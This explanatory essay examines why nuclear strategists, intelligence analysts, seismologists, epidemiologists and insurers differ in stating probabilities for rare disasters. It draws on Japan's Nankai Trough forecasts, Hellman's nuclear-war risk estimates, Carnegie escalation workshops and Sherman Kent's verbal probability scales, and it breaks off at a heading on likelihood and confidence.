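# Why expert communities differ in their willingness to put numbers on rare disasters

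## What does it mean to give a rare disaster a probability?

Nuclear strategists, intelligence analysts, epidemiologists, seismologists and insurers all have to judge disasters that seldom happen or have never happened, such as a nuclear war, a surprise attack, a new pandemic, a great earthquake, or a storm large enough to bankrupt an insurance company. They can state such a judgment as a probability, a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) for how likely the event is. Some professions routinely give probabilities in public. Others prefer words, describe what could happen without saying how likely it is, or work out figures that outsiders never see.

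Japan's government publishes the chance that a great earthquake will strike along the Nankai Trough, a trench off the country's Pacific coast, within the next 30 years. In 2025, an official committee put it at about 60–90% or higher and also listed 20–50%, from a different model, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's article *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025). In July 2026, the South China Morning Post still quoted the higher range as the government's figure in *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026).

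No government maintains a public figure of this kind for nuclear war, though Britain and the United States have come close. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government gives "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" a likelihood of 1–5%, down from 5–25% in its *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). The UK Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* describes the scenario as a limited nuclear conflict between two other states, after one of them wrongly concludes that an attack is imminent. British likelihoods cover the next two years for malicious risks and the next five for all others, and a war that starts by mistake could count as either. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* acknowledges that a scenario exists for a nuclear attack on Britain itself, but the scenario is classified.

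American figures are older and more scattered. *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (ajj, 2022) collects public estimates from officials and officially sponsored researchers. Their estimates of the likelihood of war fall from 10% a year at the start of the Cold War to 0.1% a year in the 1980s.

### Frequency and degree of belief

Statisticians use the word "probability" in at least two ways. One is long-run frequency, the number of events divided by the number of occasions. In *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, a chapter on assessing the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail, the statistician Booker illustrates this with a jar of a hundred marbles, twenty of them red. The probability of drawing a red marble is 0.20 because over many draws about a fifth will be red.

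Probability can also mean a degree of belief, or subjective probability, which is how strongly a person expects an event given what they know. Booker explains this with a bet. An expert who gives a 0.90 probability to a terrorist attack within three months should be willing to stake $0.90 on a bet that returns $1.00 in total if the attack happens. If 0.90 is right, the bet breaks even on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* raises the possibility that these interpretations describe different concepts, in which case nobody has to choose one for all purposes. Forecasters commonly use both, and a natural starting point for a degree of belief is the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past.

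Calculating a frequency requires a set of similar occasions. The Nankai Trough has produced at least nine great earthquakes since 684, which is a small number, but enough to calculate a rough rate. Nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states has never happened. The United States dropped two nuclear weapons in 1945, on a country that had none, and nobody has used one in war since. The observed frequency over those 81 years is zero, but hardly anyone would conclude that the chance is zero. The record is also weak evidence of how small the chance is, because a steady risk of 1% a year would leave 81 years free of war about 44% of the time, and a risk of 0.1% a year would do so about 92% of the time.

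Anyone who gives a probability for an unprecedented event is reporting a degree of belief, even if it draws on models or history. The figure isn't arbitrary on that account, because the forecaster can give reasons for it, should revise it when new evidence arrives, and has to keep it consistent with other figures. For example, the chances of war and no war must add up to 1.

### Randomness and ignorance

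Now suppose that either 5 or 35 of the hundred marbles are red, with even odds. The chance that the next marble is red is still 20%, the average of 5% and 35%. When the jar was known to hold exactly twenty red marbles, all the uncertainty came from the randomness of the draw (aleatory uncertainty), and studying the jar further would not have helped anyone guess the next marble. Now part of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many marbles are red (epistemic uncertainty), and a few trial draws would reduce that part.

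Japan's two ranges differ because of ignorance in this sense. Both calculations are for the same trough, and the committee holds that scientists cannot yet tell which model is better. The UK government deals with the problem by giving each likelihood score a separate confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind the analysis.

People disagree about whether a probability should cover ignorance at all. Booker thinks that probability theory describes only uncertainty about how an undetermined event will turn out, and that it is poorly suited to conflicting information or a missing theory. People who treat probability as degree of belief reply that averaging over the two possible jars is a good way to handle not knowing which one is on the table. But their method requires someone to supply the even odds between the jars, and comparable odds are hard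 to supply for nuclear war.

### Converting between time spans

A probability for a disaster needs a time span. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Hellman uses "the risk of a nuclear war" to mean its probability per year. Japan's committee uses a span of 30 years, so readers have to convert such figures before comparing them.

If the chance of an event in any one year is p, the chance of a year without it is 1 − p. The chance of n such years in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one event in n years is everything else:

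1 − (1 − p)^n

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of 30 years without one is 0.99 to the 30th power, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one. Adding the annual chances would give 30%, and over a long enough period the total would pass 100%. Small annual differences grow large over decades. The highest and lowest of the American Cold War estimates, 10% and 0.1% a year, become 96% and 3% over 30 years.

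The formula holds only if the chance is the same every year and one year's outcome does not affect the next. Earthquakes on a fault don't meet these conditions because strain builds up between them, and Japan's higher range comes from a model in which the chance grows with time. The formula also assumes that p is known. If exactly 20 marbles in the jar are red, and each marble is put back after it is drawn, the chance of at least one red in ten draws is 89%. If the number of red marbles is equally likely to be 5 or 35, the chance is only 69%, because ten draws from a jar with five red marbles will probably produce none. Uncertainty about an annual rate likewise makes the long-run chance lower than the average rate would suggest.

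Engineers and insurers often prefer the return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. Salditch and Stein (2021), in *Do PSHA maps overpredict or are there shaking deficits*, give the relation that earthquake hazard maps use, in which P is the chance over t years and T is the return period:

P = 1 − exp(−t/T)

This is the same rule as before, but it treats time as continuous instead of counting in yearly steps. Setting P to 10% and t to 50 years gives T = −50 / ln(0.9), or about 475 years. A map of the shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years is therefore a map of "475-year" shaking, which has an annual chance of about 0.21%. The phrase misleads people who take it to mean that such shaking comes every 475 years. The chance of at least one such event in any given 475 years is 63%, and under this formula a site that shook last week faces the same odds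 as one that has been still for centuries.

The chance that shaking or a financial loss will exceed a stated value within a stated time is called an exceedance probability. It also gives a prediction about many places at once. If a 475-year map is right, about 10% of its sites should see stronger shaking than the map shows within 50 years, and about 29% within 162 years, the length of the Californian record that Salditch and Stein assembled.

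### Getting a number out of experts

When counting past events can't settle a disaster's probability, the number has to come from people's judgment. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' probabilities and combining them. In Booker's outline, most of the work comes before any expert gives a number. The organisers choose the experts, define the event, revise the wording of the questions and choose the form of the answers. They interview in person where possible, ideally with one interviewer who knows the subject and another who knows elicitation, and they press each expert for the reasoning behind an answer. Booker rates mailed questionnaires lowest, because they reveal little about how the experts think and leave the most room for bias.

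Much of this effort goes into countering biases that psychologists have described. Experts anchor on a first impression and adjust it too little. They are also overconfident. When an interviewer asks for a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, they can give one that is two or three times too narrow. They also find what they hope to find. Booker's example is the dispute between the scholars Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, in which Waltz argued that nuclear deterrence works and Sagan used the same history to argue that it is prone to fail.

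Breaking the question into parts often helps. The National Academies, in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), describe how an analyst can compute the probability of a scenario from conditional probabilities, each the chance of one event given that the earlier ones have happened. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance of a grave crisis in a given year, a 20% chance that such a crisis leads to fighting, and a 5% chance that the fighting leads to nuclear use. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.1% a year. The analyst might be able to estimate the frequency of crises from history, but the probability of the last step remains a matter of belief, and the total omits any path to war that the analyst failed to think of.

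Booker is wary of asking experts for probabilities. An expert may give an event a probability of 0.05 and later give a probability of 0.90 that it won't happen, though the two should add up to 1. Hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in ten million. For experts who don't already think in probabilities, she recommends betting odds, rankings or comparisons. This probably makes for better interviews, but a ranking can't go into the formula for n years, so anyone who needs an annual rate has to get it some other way.

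### Checking the numbers

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match the outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Judging calibration takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and good calibration alone is not very useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

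The Brier score also rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. It is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a ceasefire that happens, and 60% to a change of government and 20% to a flood that do not. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average about 0.14. Someone who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

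Scoring forecasts of rare disasters by their squared error usually reveals little about which forecaster is better. Two forecasters who put the chance of a catastrophe next year at 1% and 0.1% disagree tenfold, yet if no catastrophe occurs they score 0.0001 and 0.000001, a difference too small to notice among the scores of ordinary forecasts.

### Calculating, publishing, acting, scoring

A community that has a number can keep it private, publish it, act on it, or let others score its accuracy, and doing one of these does not commit it to the others. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment, and for some of the most sensitive risks it gives only an average over a whole group, or no position at all. By contrast, ajj reports that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, once published a probability of about 0.11% a year for a war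 that destroys the principal cities of the United States, Russia and China, while noting that it does not insure against a third world war.

Governments can also act on a number without stating it, or act without one. ajj calculated that the projected costs of the US terrorism insurance programme implied, as of 2022, about a 0.3% chance per year of an attack that kills at least 50,000 people. The National Academies studied how American officials handle nuclear risk and found few analyses of the overall chance of war. Officials pointed instead to the judgment of leaders who draw on intelligence. British health planners work from scenarios, which the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) warns "are not a prediction".

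Scoring is the most demanding, because somebody has to fix a number, define the event, set a deadline, and show all three to people who may find the forecast wrong. Salditch and Stein could test California's hazard maps because the maps were public and gave definite values. Britain's estimate of 1–5% for a nuclear war between other states would be harder to test, since a scorer would first have to pick a number within that range. The five communities compare broadly as follows.

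| Community | Calculates privately | Publishes | Acts on the number | Has it scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strategists | Effects of attacks, often; chance of war, seldom | Some individuals do; governments rarely | Seldom; leaders use judgment | Hardly ever |
| Intelligence analysts | Yes, often as a phrase tied to a range of percentages | Rarely; most assessments stay secret | Yes, as one input to policy | Occasionally, by researchers |
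| Epidemiologists | Often for an outbreak under way; less often for the next pandemic | Outbreak forecasts, yes; pandemic odds, seldom | Plans rest mostly on scenarios | Outbreak forecasts only |
| Seismologists | Yes | Yes, for periods of decades | Yes, in building codes and preparedness | Partly, against recorded earthquakes and shaking |
| Insurers | Yes, by simulating many possible disasters | Seldom in full | Yes, in prices and reserves | Mostly through their own losses |

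## Why do nuclear strategists calculate attacks but seldom the chance of war?

Since the 1950s, nuclear strategists have calculated how many missiles would survive a surprise attack, how many warheads it takes to destroy a silo, and how likely a bomb is to go off in a plane crash. They have put far less effort into calculating the chance that a war will start. Engineers could test weapons and measure the results, but nobody could rerun a superpower crisis many times to see how often it ended in war.

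### How to calculate an attack

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute founded in 1948, did much of the early work. By 1956 its analysts had assessed how well American bases would survive a Soviet intercontinental missile attack, according to the 2023 volume of the National Academies' study of nuclear risk. This analysis helped introduce the distinction between a first strike, which aims to cripple the enemy's nuclear forces, and a second strike, which retaliates with whatever forces survive. A strategic exchange calculation models both in turn.

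It begins with one warhead and one target. Strategists describe a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target, and it depends on the warhead's yield and on how strongly the target is built. If the misses follow a bell curve that is the same in every direction, the chance of destroying the target is:

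1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)^2)

When the two lengths are equal, the exponent is 1 and one warhead has a 50% chance of destroying the target. A second warhead, if its miss is independent of the first, halves the target's chance of survival, so two warheads have a 75% chance. Accuracy matters more than yield. Halving the CEP raises the exponent to 4 and one warhead's chance to 94%. Reaching 94% without improving accuracy would take about eight times the yield, because the radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield.

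The analyst then repeats the calculation for whole arsenals. Suppose one side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and the other aims two warheads at each silo, each with a 50% chance of destroying it. About 250 missiles survive to retaliate. If the attacker halves the CEP, only about four survive. These figures depend on the assumption that the two warheads succeed or fail independently. If a guidance fault sends both wide in the same direction, the second is nearly useless.

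In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a vulnerable enemy is also dangerous. If both sides expect to do better by striking first, each has to worry that the other will, and a crisis could push either into attacking. Strategists therefore use exchange calculations to judge first-strike stability, which is high when neither side gains much by going first. According to the National Academies, such analyses inform choices such as force structures, alert levels and arms control agreements.

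American analysts used this method to assess START II, a treaty signed by the United States and Russia in 1993 that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. One missile with ten warheads can attack five silos with two warheads each. With a 75% chance of destroying each silo, it would destroy almost four missiles on average. If every missile carries a single warhead, the attacker uses two missiles for each silo attacked and runs out faster than the victim does. The analysts therefore judged the ban a major step towards stability, though the treaty never took effect. They could reach that judgment without knowing how often crises happen or how leaders behave in them, which they would have needed to know to estimate the chance of war.

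Weapons engineers went further and put a probability on accidents. The conventional explosive in a nuclear weapon has to squeeze the core from all sides at once, but a fire or crash might set off the explosive at a single point. The American "one-point safety" rule requires that the chance of this causing a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million. Engineers checked their designs with probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a failure into a chain of steps and estimates the probability of each. The one-in-a-million limit assumes the explosive has already gone off, so it leaves out how often bombers crash. It also leaves out what a government would do if a weapon went off during a grave crisis, and the National Academies found that few assessments explored the government's response in detail.

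### War as a matter of judgment

In the 1960s, analysts who wanted to know whether a crisis would escalate increasingly used war games, in which participants play the leaders of the opposing sides. A game can reveal a route to war that nobody had thought of, but it is a poor source of probabilities because organisers can run only a few games and the players know that nobody will die.

Strategists continued to leave the chance of war to judgment. In 1979, NATO decided to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on them. Military analysts compared the forces on each side, but the National Academies committee knew of no assessment of how much the deployments would change the risk of nuclear war. In the 1990s, the United States paid to dismantle and secure weapons in the former Soviet Union. Analysts studied the engineering, cost and politics of the projects, but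 few if any published work on how the projects affected the risk of war.

In 2023 the National Academies committee concluded that the numerical result of an overall risk analysis "may have little or no policy relevance", because direct evidence is scarce and decision makers may be unwilling or unable to take in the uncertainty. It saw more value in laying out scenarios and finding gaps in the evidence. It also reported that the US government routinely requests and uses risk analyses of narrower problems, such as the reliability of a country's stockpile or the chance that a detector at a border crossing will register a given level of radiation.

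The National Academies contrast nuclear war with earthquakes, which scientists have studied with elaborate computer models for more than 50 years. People's decisions affect the chance of war much more directly than the chance of an earthquake, and adversaries react to one another's decisions. Experts disagree even on the direction of some effects, such as whether missile defences make war more or less likely.

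The 2024 volume, which drew on seven months of classified meetings, describes one notable exception to the general lack of overall assessments. Staff at US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, use a tool to assess the "risk of strategic deterrence failure" for each nuclear-armed adversary, and they update the assessment daily. According to the National Academies, the commander summarises it for the Secretary of Defense every week, and the President received a direct briefing on it at least twice early in the Ukraine crisis. The tool is qualitative and excludes accidental and inadvertent launches. Other agencies either did not know of it or dismissed it.

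The difficulty of predicting human intentions can't be the whole explanation, because nuclear terrorism also depends on intentions, and the Department of Homeland Security calculates probabilities for it. However, in *Reflections*, Scouras, a nuclear risk analyst at Johns Hopkins University, recalls that a National Academy of Sciences report called the department's similar assessment of bioterrorism fundamentally flawed.

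The division of labour in Washington also helps explain why estimates are rare. Intelligence agencies study what adversaries want and can do, but under long-standing oversight rules they do not analyse how American plans interact with those of an adversary. The chance of war depends on both sides, so the agencies that know most about the adversary are barred from analysing half of the problem. Secrecy and deterrence give officials further reasons not to discuss the chance of war.

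### Hellman's chain of events

Hellman wanted to show that an outsider could get a rough number anyway. In 2008 he published what he believes was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. His teaching handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) explains how he considered a single route to war, a new crisis over Cuba, and multiplied four estimates.

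| Step | Basis | Estimate | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a Cuban crisis | Three in 50 years | 6% a year | 6% a year |
| The event leads to a major crisis | One of the three did | 1/3 | 2% a year |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | Recollections of the 1962 crisis | 10–50% | 0.2–1% a year |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | Judgment | 10–50%, as his final result implies | 0.02–0.5% a year |

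The three events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a crisis. Hellman compared the risk he calculated to that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each designed to have at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure per year. He regards this estimate as a lower bound because it ignores every crisis that does not involve Cuba.

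There is very little evidence for the first two steps, although they look like base rates. For an event that has happened once in 50 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the annual probability runs from about 0.05% to 11%. Hellman also had to decide which events counted as possible beginnings of a crisis, and a longer list would have lowered the share that led to one.

The third step has no observed frequency, so Hellman relied on estimates from people involved in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said up to one in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman gave less weight to the two advisers because they did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet forces on the island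 had battlefield nuclear weapons. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, is less sure that this justifies discounting their estimates. Kennedy didn't know about the torpedoes either, and both advisers could have allowed for unpleasant surprises.

In his later chapter on risk assessment, Hellman dropped the first step and counted one major crisis in 66 years. He then looked for figures that were clearly too high and too low. A risk of 10% a year is too high, since the world would have had only about a 0.1% chance of getting through those 66 years without a nuclear war. He considers 0.1% a year too low because, at the historical rate, a thousand years would bring about 15 major crises, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. That leaves about 1% a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%.

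The argument for Hellman's lower limit depends heavily on how close the 1962 crisis came to nuclear war. If each such crisis has a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, one crisis every 66 years gives a risk of 0.5% a year. If Bundy's estimate of one in 100 is right, the risk from major crises is about 0.015% a year, far below Hellman's limit, and 15 crises would pass without a nuclear war about 86% of the time. Both estimates came from well-informed men, and the evidence from 1962 fits both.

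Hellman has since come to see the danger as greater. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, the risk would rise from about 1% to about 17% a year.

### Sixty incidents and no probability

Hellman's method treats near misses as evidence of risk. He illustrates this with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accident until July 2000. Its tyres, however, had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash began when a tyre burst, rupturing a tank and starting a fire. Counting tyre failures could have revealed the danger while Concorde's crash record was still perfect.

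In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to use past incidents to help estimate the chance of nuclear war. Their model has 14 connected scenarios on two main branches, in which a state either deliberately strikes first or strikes because it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. They matched the scenarios to 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, the only war in which anyone has used nuclear weapons. Given a probability for each scenario, the model would produce a total probability of nuclear war.

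They declined to supply those probabilities, which they said would take "considerable guesswork". A burst tyre is a definite event, but historians disagree about how close most of the 60 incidents came to war, and some think that none since 1945 came close. For example, accounts differ about what happened on one of the Soviet submarines near Cuba. In some, its commander ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, the commander was angry but never close to firing. Hellman suggests a probability of around 25% for the use of the torpedo if the first version is correct. If the second is correct, the probability would be close to zero.

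Baum and colleagues still want someone to quantify the chance of nuclear war, because some policies make one kind of nuclear war less likely and another more likely. Keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice probably makes a deliberate attack less likely, since the attacker can't hope to destroy them on the ground, but it makes a launch on a false alarm more likely. A government that chooses an alert level has to weigh these changes in probability against each other, even if nobody writes the figures down. Yet the three researchers found only about ten studies from seven decades of nuclear weapons that modelled or estimated the chance of nuclear war.

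### The case against numbers

In October 2022, as Russia bombarded Kyiv, commentators put the chance that the war would turn nuclear at 10% to 25%, with one giving a figure of 16.8%. *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, objected to making such estimates. The commentary argues that past frequency is no guide when the event is so rare, and it quotes the RAND economist Alain Enthoven, who once told an Air Force general, "I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." It considers subjective probabilities no better, because people with the same information give wildly different figures, and nothing can show which of them is right or how to combine them. It adds that even teams of forecasters with strong records need a base rate to start from.

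The commentary also identifies a likely bias in outsiders' estimates, which tend to rise with each threat and seldom fall because outsiders see Russia's public threats but not the private efforts to calm things down. It recommends that analysts treat nuclear use as possible but of unknown likelihood, and work on closing off the paths to it. In the case of Ukraine, that meant reducing whatever President Putin might hope to gain from a limited strike.

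According to the commentary, Baum replies with the usual defence of degrees of belief, that forecasters can revise them as evidence arrives. In March 2022 his co-author de Neufville, a forecaster with a strong record, estimated a 4% chance that the use of nuclear weapons would kill at least one person by July 1. No such death occurred, but the absence of one unlikely event does little to answer the complaint that there is no way to tell good estimates from bad ones.

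The alternative still involves probabilities. Brookings allows analysts to say that nuclear use is more likely than it was yesterday, and advises policymakers to attend to the most salient paths. Both involve comparing likelihoods, even without figures. If public threats inflate estimates, forecasters who know this can adjust downwards.

Scouras instead criticizes the quality of the estimates. Published figures range from zero to certainty, as did the answers to a 2005 survey of experts, and most come from intuition or very simple analysis. He also criticizes the best-known substitute for a probability, the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has set at various numbers of minutes to midnight since 1947. Nobody has defined its scale, so ten minutes need not mean half the danger of five. The clock also does not reflect short emergencies such as the Cuban missile crisis,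 which fell in a period when it showed declining danger.

In *Reflections*, Scouras judges that probabilistic risk assessment cannot yet give a definitive answer about deterrence. He also distrusts calculations that compound a constant annual risk over many decades, because the world changes too quickly for anyone to know the risk will stay constant. But he thinks even a very wide range of estimates can be useful. If careful experts cannot say whether the risk is high or low, officials have no good reason to assume it is low.

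### Thirty-six experts and six thresholds

Officials do think about the odds of nuclear use. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, who explained American caution over long-range weapons for Ukraine by saying that even a rise from 5% to 15% in the chance of Russian nuclear use was extremely serious. In 2022, American intelligence had reportedly put the chance at 50% if Ukraine encircled Russian troops at Kherson.

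Forecasters with excellent records can disagree widely on such questions. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London within the next month. Their estimates ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion, a four-million-fold difference.

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment held three one-day workshops to find out whether this kind of disagreement was normal and whether it left policymakers anything they could use. The workshops dealt with war between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Thirty-six people completed the exercise, including skilled forecasters, nuclear policy experts and country specialists. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, all beginning with 25 deaths. Participants discussed how the crises might escalate but kept their probabilities to themselves so that they would not anchor on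 one another's figures.

The exercise used a ladder of six thresholds, numbered from 0 to 5:

- 0: the opening crisis
- 1: 100 more deaths
- 2: the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
- 3: the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
- 4: the United States uses one
- 5: the adversary strikes a US state with nuclear weapons, which the organisers counted as all-out war

Participants gave a conditional probability for each step up the escalation ladder, and could add probabilities for jumps that skipped a threshold. Sixteen paths lead from the bottom to the top. Multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding the results gives the chance that the crisis ends in all-out war.

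In one of the China scenarios, the highest and lowest results differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis recurred every second, all-out war would break out after an average of 11 seconds by one participant's figures, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. The nuclear experts were neither more nor less pessimistic than the forecasters.

Some of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. Giving each of the five steps a 10% chance produces an estimate of one in 100,000, while giving each a 1% chance produces one in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the war. The organisers attribute the spread mainly to real differences over how escalation works. They probably understate how much of the extreme range comes from people's poor feel for tiny probabilities, although they concede that some of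 the smallest estimates do not differ meaningfully and that some participants struggled with conditional probability. For their main comparisons, they excluded the highest and lowest 15% of answers, and the remaining estimates still differed by many orders of magnitude.

Most participants said that escalation was very hard to predict, but their own probabilities showed a confidence that the discussion had hidden. On average, these implied a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would come about by one particular path out of the 16. Participants disagreed about which path, and in every scenario they had at least five different favourites.

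They agreed more about where to reduce the risk. For each step, the organisers calculated how much the chance of all-out war would fall if that step became 1% less likely, and the rankings were fairly similar in all three workshops. The last three steps, from a nuclear alert to regional use, then to American use, then to a strike on a US state, ranked highest. People can agree on these rankings while disagreeing wildly about the total risk, because a step's rank depends on the share of that risk that passes through it. Along any one path, cutting a step's probability by 1% cuts the probability of the whole path by 1%, whether the step began at 50% or at 0.05%.

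Part of the agreement comes from the design. The measure includes only wars that reach the top of the ladder, which favours the steps just below it. Participants also had to give probabilities for single steps but not for jumps, which may have led them to picture escalation as one step at a time. The result was also hard to use, because participants often struggled when the organisers asked them for a practical way to make their own highest-ranked step less likely.

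The Carnegie Endowment considers an earlier step, putting nuclear forces on alert, more promising. The estimates implied a 40–45% chance that, if the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, it would do so before the conflict had killed 100 people. Governments have put nuclear forces on alert several times without using them, so analysts who want to make an early alert less likely have actual cases to study.

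## Why do intelligence agencies prefer words to numbers?

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies told their government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Yugoslavia was a communist state that had broken with Stalin, and the agencies had noticed military preparations in the Soviet satellite countries. Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which worked on the text. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65%. The planner was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds.

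Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Some had thought an attack unlikely and others had expected one, but they had all agreed to the same sentence. No attack came. If they had recorded numbers, the Brier score would have been 0.04 for the most doubtful member and 0.64 for the most worried, but nobody could have distinguished the two forecasts from the phrase alone.

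### Poets and mathematicians

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, tried to fix the vocabulary. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, then saw that these distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They started again from the numbers and kept five levels:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
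- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. Analysts were to use it without an adjective, which ruled out "serious possibility." Brookings later recommended treating nuclear use in Ukraine in much the same way, as possible but of unknown likelihood.

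Analysts found it hard to refuse to give an estimate. Kent describes officials who asked what the analysts were paid for, or threatened to take the question to someone who knew less. The analysts sometimes gave in and supplied an estimate, which they called an assumption for planning. Once they had to set out in tables how a foreign country might divide a future stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist, and they printed a red warning across the tables in case someone separated them from the text.

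Some of Kent's colleagues opposed the whole scheme. He called them the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians". The poets thought that writing about human affairs could convey only a general sense, and one of them accused Kent of giving language a bogus precision. Kent conceded their point that many readers were poets too and would miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer expressed it. He also had trouble getting his superiors to keep to the list of phrases, because nobody was going to tell the director of the CIA that he had added an unlisted phrase to a draft.

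Kent gave up the idea of printing the chart in every estimate. According to an introduction the CIA later added to his essay, his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, tried printing percentages in two of its main series of reports, but dropped the experiment.

### The present scales

Two intelligence failures revived the subject: the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2002 estimate that Iraq was continuing to develop weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly. The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies. An analyst who expresses a likelihood must choose from two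 sets of seven terms, and each term corresponds to a range of percentages.

According to the UK government, Britain's scale began in the early 2000s at Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence. The current version, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
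|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
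| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Both scales still appear to be in force. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list of intelligence directives still dated ICD 203 to January 2015, though it included 2025 changes to other directives. The British guidance dates from March 2025, and the government's page showed no later update in June 2026.

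The American and British scales define some of the same words differently. An American analyst can call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", the sort of phrase Kent wanted to abolish. The British scale also leaves gaps between its ranges, and a chance of exactly 50% falls into one of them.

The verbal scales are too coarse at the bottom to distinguish between rare disasters. The lowest American band starts at 1%, so an analyst who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 100,000 has no phrase for it and must use the one meant for one in 100. The lowest British band goes down almost to zero and covers both. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected death toll is 10,000 at one in 100 and 10 at one in 100,000. Higher up, the scales are much finer. On the American scale, probabilities described as "unlikely" and "likely"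 differ at most fourfold, from 20% to 80%. Hellman's figure of about 1% a year for nuclear war just fits the lowest American band, but the 0.015% that follows from Bundy's recollection of the Cuban missile crisis falls far below it.

Analysts may not use the scale much anyway. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts used "likely" and "unlikely" in their ordinary sense, and delivered much of their best work by email or phone. The writer proposes four broad bands instead of seven. That would probably suit most questions about what a foreign leader will do next, but it would make the scale even cruder for dangers below 1%.

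### Likelihood and confidence

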